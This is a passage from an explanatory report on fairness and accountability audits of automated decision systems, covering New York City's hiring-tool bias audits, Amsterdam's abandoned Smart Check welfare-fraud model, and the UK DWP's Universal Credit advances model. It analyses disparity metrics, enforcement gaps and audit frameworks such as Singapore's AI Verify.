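The selection rate is lowest if the tool selected none of the unknown applicants and highest if it selected all of them. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be black, another 50 applicants did not state their race, and the highest selection rate for any racial group was 50%. The published impact ratio would be 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

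- **Lower bound:** 40/150 is 26.7%, and dividing by 50% gives a ratio of 0.53.
- **Upper bound:** 90/150 is 60%, and dividing by 50% gives a ratio of 1.2.

An upper bound above 1 means that black applicants might really have been the most selected group. The audit is therefore consistent with anything from a serious disadvantage to a clear advantage.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown demographics, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. If black applicants made up 30% of the known applicants in the example, 15 of the 50 unknown applicants would be black, and the ratio would lie between 0.70 and 0.96. Under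 this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls to 28%.

The true share of doubtful ratios is uncertain. The milder assumption may be too optimistic, since people who withhold their race probably differ from those who state it, and Gerchick and colleagues concluded from earlier research that the assumption was unlikely to hold. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 when the auditor reported them. Even 28% is a large share for audits that some employers present as proof that their tools are unbiased.

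A small change to the law would narrow these ranges by requiring employers to publish how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which they already know. Suppose the summary in the example showed that the tool had selected 20 of the 50. The lowest ratio would then be 0.62, from adding only the 30 rejected applicants to the group (40/130), and the highest would be 1, from adding only the 20 selected applicants (60/120). Gerchick and colleagues recommend for this reason that auditors report results for people with unknown demographics.

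### Employers that publish nothing

Researchers can find audits only from employers that chose to publish them. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These percentages are not compliance rates, because an outsider cannot tell why an employer has no published audit. The employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website. It might also be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a breach because only the employer knows whether it needed one.

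Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate could reach $547,500 in a year. But publishing a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim, which might cost far more. The law does not protect employers who publish from such claims.

This probably makes the published audits look better than the tools in use. An employer with ratios near 1 risks little by publishing them, but one with a ratio of 0.5 has a strong incentive to give the tool slightly less weight than the interview and declare that the law doesn't cover it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may partly explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

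### What the Comptroller found

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. This suits the law poorly because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no way of knowing that a tool was used.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line with questions about hiring tools,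 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

The 17 cases are potential breaches of the rules on audits and disclosure, not evidence that the tools discriminated. They show that DCWP missed problems even in documents that employers had put on their websites. It would have had much more trouble with employers that had published nothing.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because they let officials see how much an employer relies on a score. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.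 The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

The audit requirements do not seem to have changed. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still lists the rule with its 2023 effective date, and the proposed DCWP rules that WilmerHale describes are about fees and chatbots. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees, and that study might lead to changes.

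### The case for the law as a first step

Supporters can fairly say that New York acted before anyone else. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of cities and states regulating AI while there is no comprehensive national legislation. The law also created work for specialist auditors and made public the selection rates by race and sex that employers would otherwise have kept private. Researchers could criticise the random test data and the missing applicants only because the law had made employers publish audit results.

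The lack of a pass mark is also defensible. A legal minimum of 0.8 would have penalised employers for chance results in groups of 17 and given them another reason to claim their tools were out of scope. Publishing the results lets applicants, journalists and lawyers draw their own conclusions.

That defence works only if the publications are complete and easy to find, and so far they have been neither. Many of the remedies Gerchick and colleagues propose are administrative. They want employers to file every audit with the regulator before using a tool, and they want the regulator to publish all the audits in one place, in a standard format, and keep old versions when new ones are added. They could identify a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. A register would not settle which tools the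 law covers, so the city would also need a simpler definition, such as any tool that scores or ranks applicants, even if a recruiter also considers other evidence.

The harder remedies would change how audits measure bias. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing groups across the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects the thresholds employers use, testing for bias by characteristics such as age and disability, and giving auditors more access to the tools. Employers may not hold reliable data on disability, and these changes would make audits more expensive, but even a cheap audit is poor value if it uses the wrong threshold.

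Illinois and California focus on discrimination itself rather than on publishing statistics. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way. The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

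In October 2025, California's civil rights regulator brought in rules that apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Employers must keep records of the systems' data and decisions for four years. The rules do not require a bias audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test properly. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance in the state as increasingly complex.

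Neither state's discrimination rules require employers to publish selection rates by group. A rejected applicant in Chicago can rely on an explicit ban but may have to go to court to see the figures that would support a claim, while an applicant in New York City can look them up if the employer has decided that the city's law applies to it.

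## Audits of welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom

New York's audits compare how often a hiring tool selects people from each group, but they don't have to check whether it selected the right people. That check is hard to avoid when a public body uses a model to look for welfare fraud, because a wrong flag can lead to an innocent person being investigated. Amsterdam tested such a model for bias, tried to correct it and abandoned it in 2023. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found large differences between groups in its own model and kept using it.

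### Smart Check and the city's choice of metric

Amsterdam designed its model, Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of applicants. An investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated, without adding bias against vulnerable groups.

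Much of the public evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had already examined similar systems elsewhere in Europe. Rotterdam had told the newsroom's reporters that the city never ran code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, immediately released its documents and code when the reporters asked in January 2023.

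Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows staff how much each input raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, or features. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, lists their general subjects as address and housing, earlier welfare benefits, assets and income. No feature recorded sex, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some features could act as proxies for these traits. The model sent applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56.

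The city trained the model on past investigations, but staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the label was subjective, so the model may have learned caseworkers' habits along with the signs of a real mistake.

To judge fairness, the city chose the *false positive share*:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

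In the Aequitas decision tree, this is the option for an owner who wants to treat all claimants equally. The city chose it because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency.

An assessor can also calculate the false positive share without knowing the true outcomes of the people the model left alone. The drawback is that the share depends on the group's base rate:

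false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

When many people in a group warrant investigation, few can be wrongly flagged, so the group's false positive share can be small even if those few face a high risk of being flagged.

### The first test

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

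The caseworkers were also biased, but in different ways. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and applicants with a foreign nationality apparently less often than those with only Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports concluded that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it would replace.

The newsroom published these figures for the first model:

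| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The accompanying text does not name the dataset behind these figures. By these figures, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation, which fits the training and test data. But one group's false positive share is 1.29 times the other's, which also matches the 30% gap in the test on recent applications. Either way, the figures describe the uncorrected model before live use, not rates for Amsterdam's welfare applicants in general.

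Which group the model appears to disadvantage depends on the metric. A flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be innocent than a flagged non-Dutch applicant, so a city that cared most about the reliability of flags would have tried to help Dutch applicants. But an innocent non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one. The gap was only 29% on the city's own metric, the false positive share, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were innocent according to the labels. Even if the city had equalized the false positive share at 13.7%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

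Chouldechova's identity explains the 70% gap in false positive rates. The recorded odds that an application warranted investigation were about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The model also caught more of the non-Dutch cases that warranted investigation (59%, against 44% for Dutch applicants), which widened the gap, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, which narrowed the gap by nearly as much. Almost the whole gap therefore matches the difference in recorded base rates. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants' applications as warranting investigation, those base rates would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the table.

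### Reweighting the training data

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for the other applications.

For example, staff might label 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining applicants get the reverse weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, so they also come to 50 in each group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, and the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality. This is a good correction if the original difference came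 from caseworkers' prejudice, but if the difference was real, the model learns something slightly false.

The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, the city's metric, and made the model look substantially fairer than the staff. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had also been more likely to flag innocent full-time parents than innocent people without children, and that gap widened. The city had tried to correct only for nationality.

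### The live pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. (The Municipality of Amsterdam dates the pilot from April to July.) When the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer checked whether it needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third employee decided the claim.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had also hoped for fewer investigations and more rejections, but the number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that one would find something barely changed from the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

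Lighthouse Reports had difficulty explaining the drop in performance. The threshold was probably too low, since the city had trained the model on data in which over half the cases warranted investigation and then applied it to a population in which far fewer did. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias reversed direction.

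Other explanations are possible, and the published evidence doesn't settle which is right. Applicants in 2023 may have differed enough from those in 2021–22 that weights which balanced the errors on the old applications overcorrected on the new ones. Reweighting by nationality may have shifted errors onto women, particularly if most of the full-time parents were mothers. Investigators may have judged borderline cases differently once their findings affected real people.

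Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed about 1,600 applicants of each sex for the usual margin of error to exclude a gap of zero. The newsroom's account gives no margin of error for the 22% figure.

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, screening returned to caseworkers, whose decisions had shown biases of their own. Because the model had completely replaced caseworkers during the pilot, the city had no human decisions from the same period to compare with the model's. Randomly assigning half the applications to each method would have allowed that comparison.

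The Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for the algorithm, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but does not mention that the pilot went badly. In the entry, the city still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do. The earlier tests may have supported the claim about equal treatment.

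### Whether reducing one bias must increase another

Lighthouse Reports compares Amsterdam's efforts to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". It says this is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

The theorem behind this claim is weaker. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no model can satisfy all the criteria exactly, but the theorem does not rule out narrowing every gap. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the first model correctly flagged about 354 non-Dutch and 209 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged about 177 and 137, respectively. With the same base rates, a better model might correctly flag 354 and 280 and wrongly flag 130 and 110, which would narrow all four gaps.

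| Gap between the groups | First model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 9.4 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 11.5 points |

The gaps can also narrow because the model gets worse for one group. If the first model had missed another 100 of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation, and wrongly flagged only 10 fewer applications from that group, all four gaps would again have shrunk.

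The whack-a-mole description fits what happened in Amsterdam. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to move errors around than to remove them, and a designer whose model is already as accurate as the data allows will face a real trade-off. But a city that believed such trade-offs were always unavoidable might give up on better data or clearer labels, either of which could have reduced several gaps at once.

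The theorem concerns different criteria applied to the same groups. It does not imply that helping one minority must harm another, so it does not explain the worse result for parents. That result was observed in this model, and the city could have included parenthood in its reweighting to test whether the harm was avoidable.

### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Over 18 months, fraudsters made around 100,000 claims for advances, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to a committee of MPs from the most senior official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

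The department has used a machine learning model against this fraud since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, payment pauses while a caseworker reviews the request and decides whether to approve it.

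In July 2025, DWP published its first detailed analysis of the model's fairness, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The analysis covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and describes two safeguards that Amsterdam's pilot appears to have lacked.

The department also sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, to estimate how much fraud the model misses. It combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests to form a control group, which it compares with all the requests the model flagged. Caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the flagged requests as in the control group.

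The department's description of this comparison is confusing. It says that it combines the two samples "in equal proportions", but if half of the combined sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could never exceed 2, because the combined sample would have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk requests. Presumably the department samples the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, or reweights the results, so that the combined sample resembles all requests.

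Caseworkers review cases blind. They do not see a risk score and are not told that a request came from the model. Some of their cases are low-risk controls, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. This should reduce automation bias, but it does not remove caseworkers' own prejudices, because they can still see the details of the claim.

### Referral disparity and outcome disparity

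The department compares groups in two ways. *Referral disparity*, which it calls "risking disparity", is the share of a group's requests that the model flags, divided by the same share in a comparison group. *Outcome disparity* is the corresponding ratio for the share of flagged requests that caseworkers then refuse. These are ratio versions of demographic parity and predictive parity, respectively.

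Each group is compared with the group that made the most requests. The department borrows the four-fifths rule and calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The last column below multiplies the two published ratios to give the share of each group's requests that the model flagged and a caseworker refused, relative to the same share for the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct referral ratio | Flagged and refused |
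|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

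All the ratios in the two published columns differ significantly from 1 except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those flags were right only 58% as often, which suggests that it flagged older people on weaker grounds. The ratio of 49 for people over 65 needs more caution because they made up only 0.1% of the data, and most people that age cannot claim Universal Credit, so those who do are an unusual group.

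For non-UK nationals, the model comes close to predictive parity but badly fails demographic parity. A defender could say that it flagged more of them because more of their requests were fraudulent, and the almost identical success rates support this. The department adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high rate for a group of claims does not mean that the group's real members are more dishonest.

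That defence relies on caseworkers' decisions, since the department counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses payment. Suppose 10 of 100 flagged UK nationals and 7 of 100 flagged non-UK nationals are fraudsters, and caseworkers refuse them all. If caseworkers also refuse 3 honest people in the flagged non-UK group because their documents are hard to verify, the model appears to be right 10% of the time for both groups. The department could check for this by comparing refusals between the two groups among the low-risk controls. Caseworkers who treat everyone alike should refuse few honest people from either group.

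The UK model looks worse under Amsterdam's metric, the share of each group wrongly flagged. If refusals are a reliable guide to fraud, that share must have been at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, because flags on non-UK nationals were right no more often than flags on UK nationals. In Amsterdam, a ratio of 1.3 between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was among the results that prompted the city to correct its model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UK, where a wrong flag typically delays an advance by a day and may require extra evidence, while in Amsterdam it could lead to a home visit. The lighter burden may justify tolerating a larger disparity, but the department would have to make that argument openly.

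### When two disparities are "consistent"

The department considers an outcome "good" when the two ratios are consistent. It found them consistent for couples and for people who report an illness because both ratios are below 1. This is a weak test. The model flagged couples 83% as often as single people, but its flags on couples were right only 24% as often. Couples had the least reliable flags of any group in the analysis except the tiny group of people over 65, yet the department cites the results for couples as evidence that the model works well.

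Whether couples carried an unfair share of wrong flags depends on a figure that the department leaves out. If q is the share of flags on single people that were right, the false positive share for couples, relative to single people, is:

0.83 × (1 − 0.24q) / (1 − q)

If 10% of flags on single people were right, the model wrongly flagged couples 0.90 times as often as single people. If half were right, it wrongly flagged couples 1.46 times as often. A better test would be whether flags are about equally reliable in every group, and the model would fail that test for couples.

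The published ratios limit how often the model can have flagged people. It cannot flag more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over, so it flagged at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100/49.24) and 5.7% from people aged 55 to 65. Schofield puts the requests that caseworkers refused after a flag at about 7,000 over three years, or 2,300 a year. If the model flagged 1% of roughly 1.4 million requests a year, about one flag in six was correct. If it flagged 2%, about one in twelve was. Both figures are compatible with a ratio of 2.9 against the control sample, so a model can be "three times more effective" than random checks even when most of the people it flags are honest.

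### The characteristics that the department did not test

Age is the only protected characteristic in the analysis. Claimants can answer optional questions about other characteristics, but the department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the flagged claimants did. It therefore published no results by sex, race, disability or religion. It also analysed nationality, couple status and reported illness to understand the model better, but warns that none of them can be used as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

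The 70% rule protects readers from a misleading estimate, but the department could still publish bounds, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits, or survey a sample of flagged claimants. According to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have "effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". Better data collection would solve much of the problem, so "untestable" is too strong. But the public has no evidence on whether the model treats black and white claimants, or disabled and non-disabled ones, alike.

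The department also could not test combinations of characteristics. A gap by age might really be a gap by nationality, or the reverse, if non-UK claimants tend to be older or younger than UK ones.

### Why the department kept the model

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. It gave four main reasons: a person makes every decision, the figures for couples and illness were consistent, the delay to legitimate payments is small, and the model finds fraud more efficiently than random checks. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis.

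Human review is a safeguard against wrongful refusals, especially with the blind design, but the flag has already paused the payment by then. The longest delays matter most because people who need an advance are usually short of money. The median delay for legitimate requests was one day, which doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The median would still be one day if 40% of honest people waited a fortnight and the rest waited a day.

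The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* summarises the same figures more critically. It states that the model was "over referring" claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals, who were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence. The claim about older claimants follows from their lower success rate. The claim about non-UK nationals is true only if the right benchmark is an equal share of referrals. DWP calls the success rates for UK and non-UK nationals equivalent in its results, but inconsistently refers to a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals for non-UK nationals when giving its reasons.

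The financial case for the model is weak. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025, but the department has no estimate of the model's cost because it cannot separate it from other spending on data analytics. Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole prevented much more fraud indirectly, which is plausible because fraudsters may stop trying when they expect a check. The department estimates fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish that fraud fell. The department has no programme of random checks to measure advance fraud precisely.

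Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. This matters for fairness because proportionality is part of the legal test for indirect discrimination. A disparity that might be justifiable if a model saved £100 million is harder to justify if the model may not have covered its costs. The department could answer that the realistic alternative is to ask everyone for evidence, as it did when all claimants had to attend an interview before receiving an advance. Asking everyone would be more equal but slower for nearly all claimants.

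### The Independent Monitoring Authority's decision

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights that citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein kept in the UK after Brexit. It looked into concerns that the model discriminated by nationality and closed the matter on 6 August 2026 without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that IMA officials visited the department and saw classified information, which assured them that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model.

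This is useful evidence against direct discrimination, and the IMA saw material that no journalist has. It is much weaker evidence against indirect discrimination. Smart Check had no nationality feature either, but its first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. The department's own figures show that its model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, so some features must be correlated with nationality. The words "or similar" might mean that the IMA also checked for obvious proxies, such as place of birth, but its summary is not detailed enough to tell.

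The IMA's remit is also limited to EU and other European citizens, who it concluded were not at increased risk of disadvantage. Even if that is right, the conclusion does not extend to Nigerians or Indians, who are included in the published ratio for all non-UK nationals.

The retraining should eventually show how much of the disparity was avoidable. An "effectiveness assessment" of the model was due in 2026, and DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee in September, informs the committee about it. The 2024–25 figures above predate the department's promise to retrain the model, so they may not describe the current version. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published on 9 July, covers fraud and error across the benefits system but does not discuss the model.

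### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam let outsiders check far more than the UK did.

| | Amsterdam | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Code and technical documents | Released on request | Withheld |
| Features | 15, with their general subjects public | Described only as "claim characteristics" |
| Results by group | All four cells of the confusion matrix | Referral and correct referral ratios |
| Characteristics | Sex, age, citizenship and parenthood | Age, nationality, couple status and reported illness |
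| Stages | Training data, first test and pilot, before and after reweighting | One year of live use |

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. From these, Lighthouse could calculate every group metric, and it found that the city's correction had worsened the false discovery gap. However, Lighthouse had to trust the city's results. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding, though the conclusions were substantively the same.

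The UK's transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025. It repeats much of the fairness assessment but withholds details of the model's architecture, training data and scale of use under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields. Selman points out that anyone can challenge this exemption when a department uses it to refuse a freedom of information request, but has no equivalent way to challenge a transparency record.

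The department's concern is legitimate, because a fraudster who knew the model's features and threshold could adjust a claim to stay below the threshold. But this concern hardly applies to counts of correct and incorrect flags by age or nationality. The department has already published that its model flags people who report an illness about a third as often as those who do not, which seems more useful to a fraudster than the number of pensioners flagged by mistake.

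The UK also has better data than Amsterdam in one respect, because its control group includes decisions on requests that the model rated low-risk. The department could therefore estimate false positive and false negative rates for each group, with a margin of error. Publishing those estimates would not reveal how the model works.

Members of Parliament have had little more success in obtaining figures. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for a decision on payment, but the department gave no rates by protected characteristic.

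The issue is likely to affect more people soon, because the department is testing another model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff would again make all the decisions. A wrong flag could be more serious than with an advance, because claimants already depend on the payments under review for rent and food. If the department collected equality data from a sample of claimants before the launch, it could test the new model for bias on characteristics besides age.

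## How accountability is evidenced and how it differs from fairness

Accountability means that identifiable people answer for an organisation's AI systems and can correct them. Amsterdam's tests of Smart Check gave evidence about the model's fairness, showing that it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The evidence of the city's accountability is that staff looked for a problem and reported it, and somebody with enough authority stopped the pilot.

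| | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One system treats groups acceptably in one use | Known people answer for systems and can correct them |
| Unit assessed | The system, with its threshold, users and population | The organisation, or the part of it that runs the system |
| Main evidence | Decisions, outcomes and group membership | Policies, minutes, contracts, interviews and traced cases |
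| Can someone re-measure it? | Yes, from the same log | Partly, because much depends on judgement |
| How long it stays valid | Until the model, threshold, population or staff practice changes | Until key people, structures or suppliers change, or staff stop following the procedure |
| How it fails | A group bears errors or loses opportunities without good reason | Nobody notices a fault, nobody has the power to fix it, or nobody bothers |

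A fairness result applies only to the use that the assessor tested, but findings about an organization's accountability usually apply across its systems. For example, a benefits office that ignores complaints about its fraud model will probably ignore complaints about its chatbot too.

An organisation can have either accountability or fairness without the other. A hiring tool whose owner left two years ago and was not replaced may still select men and women at the same rate, but nobody is responsible for noticing if that changes.

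Two auditors may disagree about whether a committee really supervises a model, because they may interview different members or interpret the same minutes differently. A fairness measure such as the false positive rate should be the same for any assessor who calculates it from the same log.

### Technology-oriented and process-oriented audits

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) divides audits into two types that roughly match this distinction. A *technology-oriented audit* examines a system's properties, typically by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. New York's bias audits are of this type. A *process-oriented audit* examines the governance and quality management of the organisation behind the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the same division.

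Outsiders can often carry out a technology-oriented audit without the company's cooperation, for instance by sending paired applications to a hiring tool. A process-oriented audit needs access to staff and records, but it can find the source of a problem. In the benefits office, only someone who examined how staff labelled old cases would learn why the system misses so many of group B's errors.

Mökander argues that effective auditing needs both kinds, and that researchers working on one rarely talk to those working on the other. Audits may also be uneven in what they cover. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, a study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that audits focus on bias, privacy and explainability and neglect other principles.

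### AI Verify's accountability checks

In Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, accountability is the ninth principle. It has twelve outcomes, which the organisation checks off in the same way as the fairness outcomes.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Sets and reviews a policy on acceptable uses of AI, with a means of recourse | The policy, records of reviews, figures on violations |
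| 9.2 | Documents the setting in which each system will operate and how users interact with it | Internal documents |
| 9.3 | Chooses suppliers that share its approach and acts when they fall short | Selection process, letters seeking corrections |
| 9.4 | Plans how to switch systems off safely | A manual with criteria for deactivation |
| 9.5 | Assigns roles, sets up oversight, trains staff and handles incidents | Procedures, proof of a committee, attendance lists, incident plan |
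| 9.6 | Controls who can change data, code and models | Records of access rights |
| 9.7 | Settles responsibilities with suppliers, partners and customers | Correspondence, vendor assessments |
| 9.8 | Keeps versions of models and data, and logs inputs and outputs | Proof that the logging process or technology exists |
| 9.9 | Assesses bought-in models that it cannot inspect | Reasons for needing the model, efforts to learn how it was built |
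| 9.10 | Seeks feedback before and after deployment | Records of the feedback and its use |
| 9.11 | Compares AI with alternatives that do not use it | Impact assessment |
| 9.12 | Keeps an inventory of AI systems and their resources | Records of resources and risk priorities |

The 12 outcomes contain 16 processes. Unlike the fairness checks, these processes all apply to both traditional and generative AI. This makes sense because a company can set up a committee or an incident procedure without knowing what kind of model it will run.

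Almost all the evidence is documentary, and some of it proves very little. An organisation can satisfy the check on training with a list of courses and the staff who attended. The list does not show that anyone learned to recognise a biased result. For the committee, AI Verify suggests members from data science, technology, legal and compliance, risk and product, and fields such as ethics and psychology. A membership list can confirm that mix, but it does not show whether the committee ever meets or whether the head of product always overrules it.

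Outcome 9.5 also contains the check that comes closest to measuring performance. The organisation should measure how often it carries out the recommendations that follow security checks and incidents. If reviewers made twelve recommendations last year and managers acted on three, the rate is 25%. An auditor can learn more from this rate than from the incident plan.

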